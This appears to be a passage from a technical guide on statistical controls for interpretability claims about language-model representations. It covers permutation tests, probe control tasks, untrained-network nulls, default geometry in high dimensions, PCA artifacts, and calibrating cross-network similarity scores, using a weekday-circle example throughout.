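A permutation test should also repeat any layer selection that used the labels. Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, trained probes on 636 sentences rated from −5 to 5 for the state of mind they express. The activations came from four text-embedding models and from layer 24 of the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Zhao had picked layer 24 in an earlier sweep because it best reflected the ratings, and the 200 permutations did not repeat that sweep. The p-value therefore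 doesn't account for the choice of layer, though that choice is unlikely to explain a held-out R² of 0.78.

All five representations got the smallest p-value that 200 permutations allow, 1/201 or 0.005, although their R² ranged from 0.63 to 0.79. Shuffling removes every link between a sentence and its rating, including any that comes from ordinary vocabulary, so any representation that encodes which words are present should pass this test. Zhao also compared the probes with a baseline built from word counts, which is a harder test.

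A null baseline can account for a search over many candidates if it uses the best score from each shuffle. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) looked for features that were more active in one group of texts than in another. They regrouped the texts at random 200 times and recorded the largest difference among all the features each time. A feature's difference between the real groups then has to exceed the largest of tens of thousands of differences between random groups.

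### Few concepts have few orders

The number of concepts limits how small a permutation test's p-value can be, however many permutations are run. Seven days can be assigned to seven positions in 5,040 ways, but a circle fit gives the same R² when all the labels rotate around the circle or reverse direction. Each distinct order therefore appears 14 times (seven rotations in two directions), which leaves 5,040/14 = 360 distinct orders and a smallest possible p of 1/360, or about 0.003. For a straight-line fit, only reversal leaves R² unchanged, so there are more distinct orders.

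| Concept values | Orders on a circle | Smallest p | Orders on a line | Smallest p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.33 | 12 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.083 | 60 | 0.017 |
| 6 | 60 | 0.017 | 360 | 0.003 |
| 7 | 360 | 0.003 | 2,520 | 0.0004 |

A circle through four seasons or five items has too few distinct orders to reach the 5% level, however well it fits. Twelve months have almost 20 million, so the number of orders is no longer a limit.

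With seven days, the simplest approach is to score all 360 orders. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that the formula for p is then exact, provided that each relabelling comes from a different class of equivalent ones. If a researcher draws 10,000 random permutations instead, about 28 of them will reproduce the calendar order or an equivalent one, and p will again be about 0.003. The comparison needs a small tolerance so that these count as ties. Otherwise, rounding errors can make an equivalent order score lower by 10⁻¹⁶, which makes p too small.

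Searching over layers or circles can raise the smallest p-value a test can reach. If a researcher tests 32 layers separately and multiplies the smallest p by 32, the result cannot fall below 0.089. Recording the best layer's score within each shuffle avoids this problem, and a p of 1/360 is still attainable. Choosing among the three circles raises the minimum for a different reason. Doubling every day's position turns one circle into another, so the best of the three scores the same for many more relabellings. Only 120 distinct cases remain, and the smallest possible p is 0.008.

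The permutation test also shows why correct calendar order can be stronger evidence than a high R². Suppose a network distinguishes only working days from weekends, so the five working days share one point and Saturday and Sunday share another. A circle fit has an R² of 0.65 even though the points don't form a circle. A third of the 360 orders put Saturday next to Sunday and give the same R², so p = 0.33.

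Suppose the days lie on a true circle that holds 40% of the variance, with the rest spread evenly over the other four dimensions. The R² is only 0.40, barely above the chance level of 0.33, but every other order scores lower, so p = 0.003. Under the weekend explanation, if small random differences separated the days within each group, the shortest loop through all seven would follow the calendar only one time in 120.

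Finding the days in the correct order does not show that they form a closed loop, because days along a gentle arc from Monday to Sunday would pass the same test.

### Random directions and arbitrary concepts

Random directions are a natural but weak baseline for claims about a subspace. A random plane in 4,096 dimensions contains on average 2/4,096 (0.05%) of the variance, whatever the spectrum, and almost any plane chosen by looking at the activations will contain more. Fairer baselines use directions sampled in proportion to the variance of real activations, or directions found by running the same procedure on shuffled labels.

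Zhao used the second kind. Removing the direction that a probe had learned from one embedding model reduced the R² of a retrained probe from 0.79 to 0.50. Removing a direction learned from shuffled ratings left the R² at 0.79. The drop therefore depends on which fitted direction is removed.

Random directions can explain much of the variance when there are many of them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders with some components held at or near random values. These baselines explained 79% of the variance in language-model activations, compared with 85% for fully trained autoencoders. Their scores were also close to those of the trained autoencoders for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and for editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). In one of the three baselines, the directions could move up to 37 degrees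 from their random starting points, so some learning remained.

In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. Three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, mostly the ones that occurred most often. An autoencoder can therefore have high explained variance without finding most of the true directions.

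Random choices also have to match the real ones in size. A circuit study looks for the subset of a network's connections that produces a particular behaviour. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied the settings of such an analysis on GPT-2 small, obtained 7,561 circuits, and measured how often two circuits led to different summaries of where the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. The summaries differed in 73% of pairs of real circuits and 68% of pairs of random subsets with the same mix of sizes, so the real circuits looked less consistent than the random ones.

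The cause was a degenerate null. A random subset of 1,000 or more connections touches all 156 components of the network, so it always gives the same summary. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the summaries differed in 27% of pairs of real circuits and 42% of pairs of random ones.

Repeating the analysis on arbitrary concept sets tests the prompts and the search together. For the weekdays, a researcher could put seven colours or seven first names into the same templates, give each set an order in advance, and repeat every step, including the choice of layer and components. Each set provides one null score, so p can't reach 0.05 with fewer than 19 sets. Ordered sets that don't repeat, such as seven sizes from tiny to enormous, are a stricter baseline. A circle fit to seven evenly spaced points on a straight line has an R² of 0.66, so weekdays should score well above such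 sets if their circle reflects a repeating cycle.

### Control tasks for probes

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how far a probe relies on memorising a label for each word. They gave every distinct word a random label and used that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

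They tested probes for part of speech on ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The real-task scores are almost identical, but the larger nonlinear probe could have reached its score mostly by memorising. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's first two layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest this is because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

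For a weekday probe, the matching control task gives each day a random position on the circle. A probe with enough dimensions, tested on held-out templates, will do equally well on the real and random positions. Its selectivity will be near zero, which correctly indicates that its score is no evidence of calendar order.

Control tasks have drawn several objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one label in the control task. The best strategy there is therefore pure memorisation, unlike in real language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations and finds that this removes the need to tune probes against a control task.

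Low selectivity may also come from the activations themselves. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74% on the control task. That would make it the least selective probe in the study, but other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the probe alone must learn the random labels. Activations that clearly identify each word already contain most of the information needed for the control task.

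A control task can also test a specific alternative explanation. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes still had a higher AUC on the real labels, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

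### Untrained and partly trained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the photographs, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to Google's language model BERT with all its weights replaced by random numbers.

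The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the random network and averaged the activations over each sentence. At each layer, they correlated the principal components with whether the review was positive or negative. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level without correction for multiple tests, and a probe predicted the sentiment of held-out reviews with above-chance accuracy.

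Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations, but the probe succeeds for a different reason. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average depends on which words a sentence contains, and words such as "terrible" predict the sentiment.

The paper therefore proposes comparing a trained network with many randomised copies of itself. The p-value formula is the same as for shuffled labels, with each random network providing one null score. The researchers tried the test on three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks:

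| Task | What the random networks keep | Result for the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | Architecture | All layers beat guessing, but none significantly beats the random networks |
| Part of speech, BERT | Architecture | Only the middle layers beat the random networks |
| Latitude and longitude of places, Pythia-160M | Architecture and trained word embeddings | The final layers clearly beat the random networks |

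This probe can't separate what BERT has learned about sentiment from the information in the words alone, so the sentiment result doesn't show that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment.

In the third task, the trained word embeddings (the vectors a network assigns to words before its first layer) gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38. The trained network's final layers exceeded the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, but most of the R² was available without any trained layers.

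The choice of what to randomise therefore matters. If weekdays are single tokens and the embeddings are random too, the seven averages will be nearly equidistant, and a circle will explain about a third of the variance whatever order the days are in. This baseline adds little beyond shuffling the labels. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the later layers tests whether those layers contribute to the circle. For numbers, even a fully random network can produce some order if the tokenizer splits them into digits, because 41 and 42 then share a token.

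The paper also lists random rotations of the activations as a null that takes little compute. This null does not work for shape fits, because a rotation does not change the pooled R² or the principal-component shares. It is useful only for claims about individual neurons or coordinate axes.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three randomised versions, one with the original starting weights and two with new random weights, with or without the trained embeddings. As another control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared, so no word had a stable representation.

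A language model described what activated each of 100 sampled features, and the researchers measured how well each description predicted where the feature was active. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and randomised networks was larger in small models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference between trained and random networks, but only in a one-layer transformer.

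In the randomised networks, most features at every layer were active on only one or a few distinct tokens, whereas features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range. "Active on the word *span*" is an easy description to write and to check, so the automated score can be high for features that reveal little about the network. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score isn't evidence that autoencoders have found something in a trained network, not that autoencoders find nothing there.

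Another check is whether a feature reappears when researchers train a new autoencoder from a different random start. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to 96 autoencoders trained on activations from the trained GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but some reappeared in almost none. These unstable features contributed little to reconstructing the activations, and their automatically generated descriptions more often mentioned surface patterns such as word fragments.

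*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for 175 features directly in the activation dimensions of three language models. The control used one untrained copy of each model, with random weights. No features reached the paper's detection threshold in the untrained copies of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and only 11 did in that of Mistral 7B. A single null network can't give a p-value below 1/2, so the evidence comes from the size of the difference between the trained and untrained models.

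Partly trained networks are a stronger comparison because they have already learned simple regularities, such as which words are common and which occur together. Pythia includes saved weights from many stages of training, so this comparison requires no new training. If a weekday circle is complete long before the model can solve weekday problems, learning to solve them can't have produced the circle, although the model may use it later.

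### Keeping smoothness and covariance

Shuffled labels are too weak a baseline when neighbouring concepts have similar activations. Suppose the activations for the numbers 0 to 99 follow a random walk in many dimensions, with no periodic structure. A circle with period 100 still explains about 61% of the variance on average, and adding a straight line raises this to about 82%. After shuffling, the same fits explain 2% and 3%. A permutation test would reject the null decisively, but only because shuffling destroys the similarity between neighbours.

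Surrogate data avoid this by keeping the smoothness of the real activations. The researcher can generate random curves in which the correlation between two numbers falls with their distance at the same rate as in the real activations, then fit the helix to each curve. A common alternative randomises the phase of every frequency in the data while keeping its strength. That null does not work for circles and most helix fits. For evenly spaced concepts, the R² of a sine and cosine depends only on the strength of their frequency, so every surrogate would score the same as the real data.

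Shuffling the labels of seven averages leaves their covariance unchanged, so a permutation test of a circle's R² already accounts for it. But the share of variance in the first two principal components doesn't depend on the labels, so shuffling can't test it. The researcher can instead build a baseline by repeatedly drawing seven random points with the covariance of the layer's activations in general and calculating the share for each draw.

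Networks trained on a different problem can also preserve smoothness. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) studied small networks that take a position and a time as input and learn to solve differential equations from physics. It tested whether probes could recover physical quantities from the networks' activations. Every quantity passed a shuffle test by more than five standard deviations, because shuffling removes the quantities' smooth variation over space and time.

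Patil and colleagues therefore replaced the shuffle test with comparisons to untrained networks and networks trained on other equations. These networks also compute many smooth functions of position and time, so they are a much harder baseline to beat. In a network trained on Burgers' equation, which describes shock waves, a probe recovered the equation's diffusion term with an R² of 0.66, while 95% of the null networks scored below 0.08.

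## Structure that appears by default in high dimensions and after long searches

In thousands of dimensions, even random points lie at nearly right angles and nearly equal distances from one another, so finding this pattern among concept averages does not by itself reveal anything about the concepts. PCA and long searches also produce regular patterns of their own.

### A few points in many dimensions

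If the d coordinates of two vectors are drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero, their dot product is a sum of d terms, about half positive and half negative, which mostly cancel. The cosine of the angle between them therefore averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. That standard deviation is 0.58 in three dimensions but only 0.016 in 4,096, where 95% of random pairs are within 1.8 degrees of a right angle.

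The vectors also have nearly equal lengths. Perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times that length apart, so the distances between random points are nearly equal. In 4,096 dimensions, these distances vary by only about 1%. Seven random points therefore come close to forming a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of an equilateral triangle.

Each point also lies outside the convex hull of the others, the smallest region without dents that contains them. Suppose each point has 2,048 coordinates with a variance of 1, and we measure all the points along the direction from the origin to one of the points. That point lies about √2,048 ≈ 45 units from the origin, while the others scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Even among a million other points, probably none would reach 6 units.

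Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the participation ratio replaces d. With a participation ratio of 10, the standard deviation of the cosine is 0.32, so a cosine of 0.3 between two centred activations is unremarkable.

For any ordering of equidistant points, some plane also shows them evenly spaced around a circle in that order. Seven equidistant weekday averages form a regular heptagon in calendar order in one plane and in alphabetical order in another, but each plane holds only a third of the variance, the share expected by chance. If a researcher chose a plane to show a circle, a plot of it is therefore evidence of a circle only if the plane holds clearly more than a third of the variance.

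### Orthogonal hierarchies and category polytopes

One dispute about how language models represent categories concerns geometry that appears by default in high dimensions. In its last step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, or logit. This score is the dot product of the final activation with a fixed vector for that token, called its unembedding vector. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) studied these vectors in Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and unembedding vectors of 2,048 dimensions.

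They required that adding the vector for "animal" to the final activation should make animal words more likely without changing the probability of mammals relative to birds. They proved that, if such vectors exist, the mammal vector is the animal vector plus a vector orthogonal to it. The vectors for a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, form the corners of a polytope (a flat-sided shape such as a tetrahedron).

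To test this, they first transformed the unembedding vector γ(y) of each token y:

$$g(y)=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,\bigl(\gamma(y)-\mathbb{E}[\gamma]\bigr)$$

This step, called whitening, gives the vocabulary the same variance in every direction. The researchers then took 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and estimated a vector for each category from its words. The cosine between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector was close to zero, as predicted. Plots showed the words of each category clustered near the corners of a polytope.

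Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the same analysis in cases where it should have failed. They used categories of about a hundred unrelated words each, and they replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with untrained ones. The plots looked much the same, so they concluded that the orthogonality and the polytopes were trivial consequences of whitening and high dimension.

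After whitening, the root mean square dot product between two tokens' vectors is √d whatever the original vectors were, the same as for independent normal vectors. If there were fewer tokens than dimensions, whitening could make their vectors exactly equidistant, and any invented hierarchy would pass the test.

The clusters appear because the same words are used to fit the category vectors and to make the plot. Suppose a category's vector is the mean of N random whitened word vectors in d dimensions. Along that mean, the N words lie on average √(d/N) standard deviations from the rest of the vocabulary. For 100 words in 2,048 dimensions that is 4.5 standard deviations, so even a nonsense category forms a clearly separate cluster. New words from the same category would not fall in that cluster. The polytopes also appear by default, since any four vectors in general position are the corners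 of a tetrahedron.

Golechha and colleagues also objected that joy and sadness, which are opposites, looked orthogonal. Park and colleagues answered that this plot didn't include an estimated vector for joy. When they estimated both vectors from the same word lists, the cosine between them was 0.22. The cosine between sadness and sadness-minus-joy was 0.68, far from the zero their theorem predicts for a parent and child.

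### Random parents, shuffled words and split data

Park and colleagues agreed that their first version had too few baselines and added more. In one, they replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the cosines moved far from zero. This is what default geometry predicts. For two vectors z and w of equal length with cosine ρ between them,

$$\cos(z-w,\;w)=-\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

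Unrelated vectors have ρ near zero, so the result is about −0.71. High dimension alone therefore can't explain why real parents and children score near zero.

The other baseline shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, which removes all meaning. The cosines still stayed near zero because the parent category's word list includes all of the child's words, as the animal list includes every mammal word. Suppose the parent has N words, each with a random vector of squared length d, and each category vector is the mean of its words' vectors. The dot product of the child's mean with the parent's mean is d/N, because only the shared words contribute. The parent mean's squared length is also d/N, so the difference between the child and parent means is orthogonal to the parent mean.

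Park and colleagues then estimated each category's vector from a separate random 70% of its words. The cosines for the real vectors stayed near zero, while those for the shuffled vectors fell to around −0.2. The drop follows from the same calculation. The dot product between child and parent is still d/N, but the parent's squared length rises to d/(0.7N) because its mean now averages fewer words. The cosine is then −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child, and −0.14 if it has five times as many.

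The split rules out set inclusion as the full explanation, but it is weaker evidence for a special hierarchical geometry than it may appear. A parent's mean is the average of its children's means, weighted by size (counting any leftover words as one more child). The dot products of child-minus-parent with parent therefore average exactly zero over the children, with the same weights, for any set of words. Estimating from 70% of the words moves this average away from zero only if the sampling noise is large compared with what the words have in common. So the real vectors passed the test mainly because the words in a category share a strong common direction. The remaining finding is that the dot products for individual children stay close to the average. This argument applies to plain means, which the researchers' estimator resembles after whitening. Without whitening, the cosines were not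 close to zero.

The clearest evidence that Gemma's vocabulary reflects WordNet's categories comes from a simpler test. Park and colleagues fitted a vector to 70% of each category's words and projected the other 30% onto it. On a scale where 1 means full membership, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. After shuffling, the average for held-out words also fell to about 0. The results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

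The paper also reports an intervention in which adding the plant-to-animal direction changed the logit difference between animal and plant words by 5.1 on average, but the difference between reptile and mammal words by only −0.06. Individual mammal–reptile pairs varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.2 logits. In any context, the change in a logit difference is the dot product of the added direction with the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors. The researchers also fitted these directions to all the words, including the ones they tested, so the averages are another description of the fitted geometry.

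The hierarchy in the vocabulary is real, but ordinary word statistics are enough to produce the surviving pattern, so it need not come from a mechanism specific to hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, constructed word vectors by assuming only that word co-occurrence decays exponentially with distance in WordNet. These vectors passed the parent–child test about as well as Gemma's, and shuffled parents again failed. The theory also predicts that the leading principal components separate broad branches first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. Gemma's unembedding vectors matched this prediction much better than shuffled ones.

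The pattern also doesn't hold for every kind of concept vector. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, built vectors from activations on texts about mathematical structures, such as groups and rings. With the estimator from the Gemma study, the parent vectors were not orthogonal to the child-minus-parent vectors. The concept vectors reflected how close two structures are in the hierarchy of definitions, but not which one includes the other.

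### How PCA makes arcs and waves

Unlike independent random points, activations for successive numbers or months often change gradually, and PCA turns gradual change into regular curves. In the simplest case, a random walk, the first principal component explains about 61% of the variance.

The reason lies in the steps between neighbouring points. Let X be the matrix with one row per point, after subtracting the mean, and let D be the matrix that subtracts each row from the next. The rows of DX are the steps of the walk. In many dimensions, independent steps are nearly orthogonal and equally long, so their table of dot products is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. The table for the points themselves, XXᵀ, is then proportional to the pseudoinverse of DᵀD, which has the same eigenvectors as DᵀD. That matrix is the same for every walk of n points. It has 2s on the diagonal, except for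 a 1 at each end, and −1s next to the diagonal. Its eigenvectors are cosine waves, so the position of point t on component k is proportional to

$$\cos\frac{\pi k\,(t-\tfrac12)}{n}$$

The share of the variance on component k is

$$\rho_k=\frac{6}{n^2-1}\cdot\frac{1}{2-2\cos(\pi k/n)}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}\quad\text{for large } n$$

*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* derives the limit on the right differently, by approximating the matrix with a circulant one (each row is the previous row shifted by one place). In that limit, 12 components explain about 95% of the variance, however many dimensions the walk has. The paper confirms the curves with a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions.

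The exact formula also applies to small sets. For a random walk of seven points, the first two components explain 63% and 17% of the variance, or 80% together, compared with about 35% for seven independent points. A calendar circle fitted to such a walk explains 66% of the variance on average, twice its usual chance level.

Plotted against each other, the first two components trace a parabola, because cos 2φ = 2cos²φ − 1, and a reader could mistake this arc for part of a circle. The plot of the second and third components looks even more like a circle. In a twelve-month random walk, March to October go once around a loop, with January and February at one end of the curve and November and December at the other.

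Similar waves arise whenever nearby points resemble each other. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) showed that PCA finds oscillating components in data that contain no oscillation. A commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), names two causes: smoothness over time or space, and shifts between similar signals.

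Suppose the similarity between two concepts depends only on the distance between them. If the concepts form a cycle, their similarity matrix is circulant, so it has sines and cosines as eigenvectors. When similarity falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest sine and cosine come first, so the first two components of the weekdays form a circle. This circle correctly describes the similarities, but it adds no information beyond the fact that neighbouring days, including Sunday and Monday, resemble each other. If the concepts don't form a cycle, the components are still approximately waves.

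*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a short argument for shifts. Suppose every neuron i responds with the same bump z(t), scaled by aᵢ and shifted in time by a small amount τᵢ. Then

$$y_i(t)=a_i\,z(t+\tau_i)\approx a_i\,z(t)+a_i\tau_i\,z'(t)$$

If all the neurons responded with the same bump and there were no shifts between them, one component would describe them all. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows that when the bumps are shifted, PCA adds a second component shaped like the slope of the bump, and further terms of the Taylor expansion add more components. Together, the components look like waves of increasing frequency. The same could happen if the dimensions of an activation responded to numbers with similar bumps centred at slightly different values.

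A researcher can check whether a curve closes by comparing distances between points, without using PCA. In a random walk through twelve months, the squared distance between January and December averages 11 times that between neighbouring months. On an evenly spaced circle, the two distances are equal.

### Similarity between two networks

Default geometry also affects comparisons between networks. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks become more alike as they grow, even when some process images and others text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two features of larger networks raise the usual similarity scores even between unrelated representations.

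The first is width, the number of activation dimensions. A common score, linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), runs the same n inputs through both networks and compares the two tables of dot products between inputs. With centred activations X and Y,

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where ‖·‖_F² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If X and Y are independent, with uncorrelated dimensions of variance 1, Gröger and colleagues prove that the cross-covariance matrix between them still has an average sum of squares of

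$$\mathbb{E}\left\lVert \tfrac{1}{n-1}X^\top Y\right\rVert_F^2=\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

The chance level of CKA therefore grows with d/n. For normal activations of equal width, it is about d/(n + d), or 0.16 when d/n is 0.19 and 0.89 when d/n is 8. With seven weekday averages in 4,096 equal dimensions, CKA would exceed 0.99 for any two networks, because the points in each set would be nearly equidistant from one another.

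Scores based on neighbours avoid most of this. Mutual k-nearest neighbours (mKNN) measures the fraction of each input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks. With n inputs, a neighbour in one network is also a neighbour in the other by chance with probability k/(n − 1), so this is the expected chance score at any width. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.01.

The second feature is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks should match, so researchers often compare every pair and report the best score. If the networks have L_A and L_B layers, there are M = L_A L_B pairs. When chance scores have mean μ and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best one satisfies

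$$\mathbb{E}[T_{\max}]\le\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for a constant C. The proof adds up the probabilities that each pair exceeds a given value, so it doesn't require the pairs to be independent. Gröger and colleagues confirmed the effect with random activations at d/n = 8, where the best CKA was higher for networks with 128 layers than for networks with 2.

Their correction uses the permutation test from the previous section. They shuffle which input in one network goes with which input in the other, recalculate the score 200 times, and take τ, roughly the 95th percentile, as the new zero:

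$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

With τ = 0.85, a raw CKA of 0.90 becomes 0.33. When the reported score is the best over all layer pairs, the same shuffle is applied to every layer, and the best score is recorded for each shuffle.

They then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison using 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairs of vision and language models, with d/n between 0.19 and 8. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

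| Score | What it compares | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Dot products between all inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | Overall shape, after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | Which inputs are nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | Alignment restricted to nearest neighbours | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

Most of the reported global convergence was therefore an effect of width and depth, but agreement about neighbours remained. This agreement does not extend to exact distances, since a version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no alignment after calibration. Comparisons between video and language models showed the same contrast between CKA and mKNN, although the mKNN trend appeared only with the two larger video models.

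Gröger and colleagues use the name "Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis" for the weaker claim that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. The hypothesis doesn't specify what the networks share. Any common information, such as the broad topic of an image, would give two networks some of the same neighbours. The remaining correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 mean the calibrated results don't rule out some global convergence.

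### Correcting for a search

A search over layers, periods, prompts or subspaces raises the best score in the same way as a search over layer pairs. Suppose a researcher fits a calendar circle to the seven weekdays in each of 32 layers and reports the best R². To keep the arithmetic simple, let each layer's activations vary along one dominant direction and be independent noise in every layer. A single fit then exceeds x with probability (1 − x)², and the best of M fits exceeds it with probability

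$$1-\left[1-(1-x)^2\right]^M$$

| Fits searched (M) | Average best R² | Value that the best R² exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 32 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

If the best layer has an R² of 0.93, its p-value is 0.005 when tested alone. With 32 layers, noise would produce a best R² at least this high 15% of the time, so the result is not significant.

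The number of effective dimensions matters as much as the length of the search. With ten equal, independent dimensions in each layer, the best of 32 random fits averages about 0.52. With 4,096 dimensions, it averages 0.34, barely above the 0.33 of a single fit. Long searches are therefore most misleading when one or two directions account for most of the variance.

A permutation test can account for choosing the best of 32 similar layers without knowing how many independent fits they amount to, which nobody knows. For each order of the weekdays, the test fits every layer using that same order and keeps the highest R². Using the same order in every layer preserves the similarity between layers. If 50 of the 360 orders, including the real one, reach an R² of 0.93 in their best layer, then p = 50/360 = 0.14. If the layers were identical copies, only about 2 orders would reach 0.93, and the p-value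 would be about the same as for a single layer.

Testing each layer against its own 5% threshold and then choosing the best still inflates the false-positive rate. With 32 independent layers of noise, at least one passes 81% of the time. Gröger and colleagues found the same inflation when they calibrated each layer pair separately before taking the maximum.

Each choice in the analysis also multiplies the number of possible fits. Ten prompt templates, 32 layers, three possible weekday circles and the 15 planes formed by pairs of six principal components give 14,400 combinations. The null analysis has to repeat the whole search, including the combinations the researcher tried and dropped. Alternatively, the researcher can choose a combination using some of the data and test it on the rest, as in nested cross-validation.

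A search over all possible planes has no finite number of planes M, but the researcher can still repeat the search for every shuffled order. If the seven averages span six dimensions and the search looks for the linear map to a plane that best arranges the days in a circle, every order gives a perfect circle, so all 360 scores tie and p = 1.

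## Testing whether the fitted shape exists between the points and is used by the model

A weekday circle can predict held-out days well and beat its null baselines even if positions between the days correspond to nothing in the model or later layers don't use the circle. Researchers can test the positions between days with activations that should fall there, and can test whether later layers use the circle by changing activations while the model runs.

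### Finding the circle and joining the points

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle without starting from the weekdays. In sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they grouped dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In one group, the seven days appeared in order around a circle. They also scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 for two-dimensional structure that doesn't split into simpler parts, and the groups for days, months and years all ranked in the top 28.

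One test of whether the circle continues between the days used phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted Mistral 7B's layer-30 activations in the weekday plane. The early versions lay closer to the previous day and the late versions closer to the next, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. The plot did not include phrases unrelated to time for comparison.

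In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) treated the circle as a continuous curve and moved along it. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer-28 activations over all questions with the same answer. After reducing these to 64 principal components, they drew a cubic spline through the seven averages. They drew a second curve through the seven average output distributions, which give the probability of each weekday and the combined probability of all other tokens.

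For each pair of days, they replaced the activation with 50 successive points between the two averages, either along the spline or along a straight line. Along the spline, probability passed from each day to the next, whereas along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours. The distance from the output curve, by one measure, was 0.34 for the spline and 0.93 for the line. They also searched for activations that would produce each point on the output curve. The resulting paths followed the spline with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for straight lines.

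Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. A spline drawn through seven equidistant averages in calendar order has seven arcs of equal length, even though the averages contain no circle. If the output distributions are also equidistant, distances along both curves are proportional to the number of days between the points, and the correlation is exactly 1. The comparison with natural outputs has a similar weakness, because the researchers also interpolated the output curve between the days.

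### Seven states around a ring

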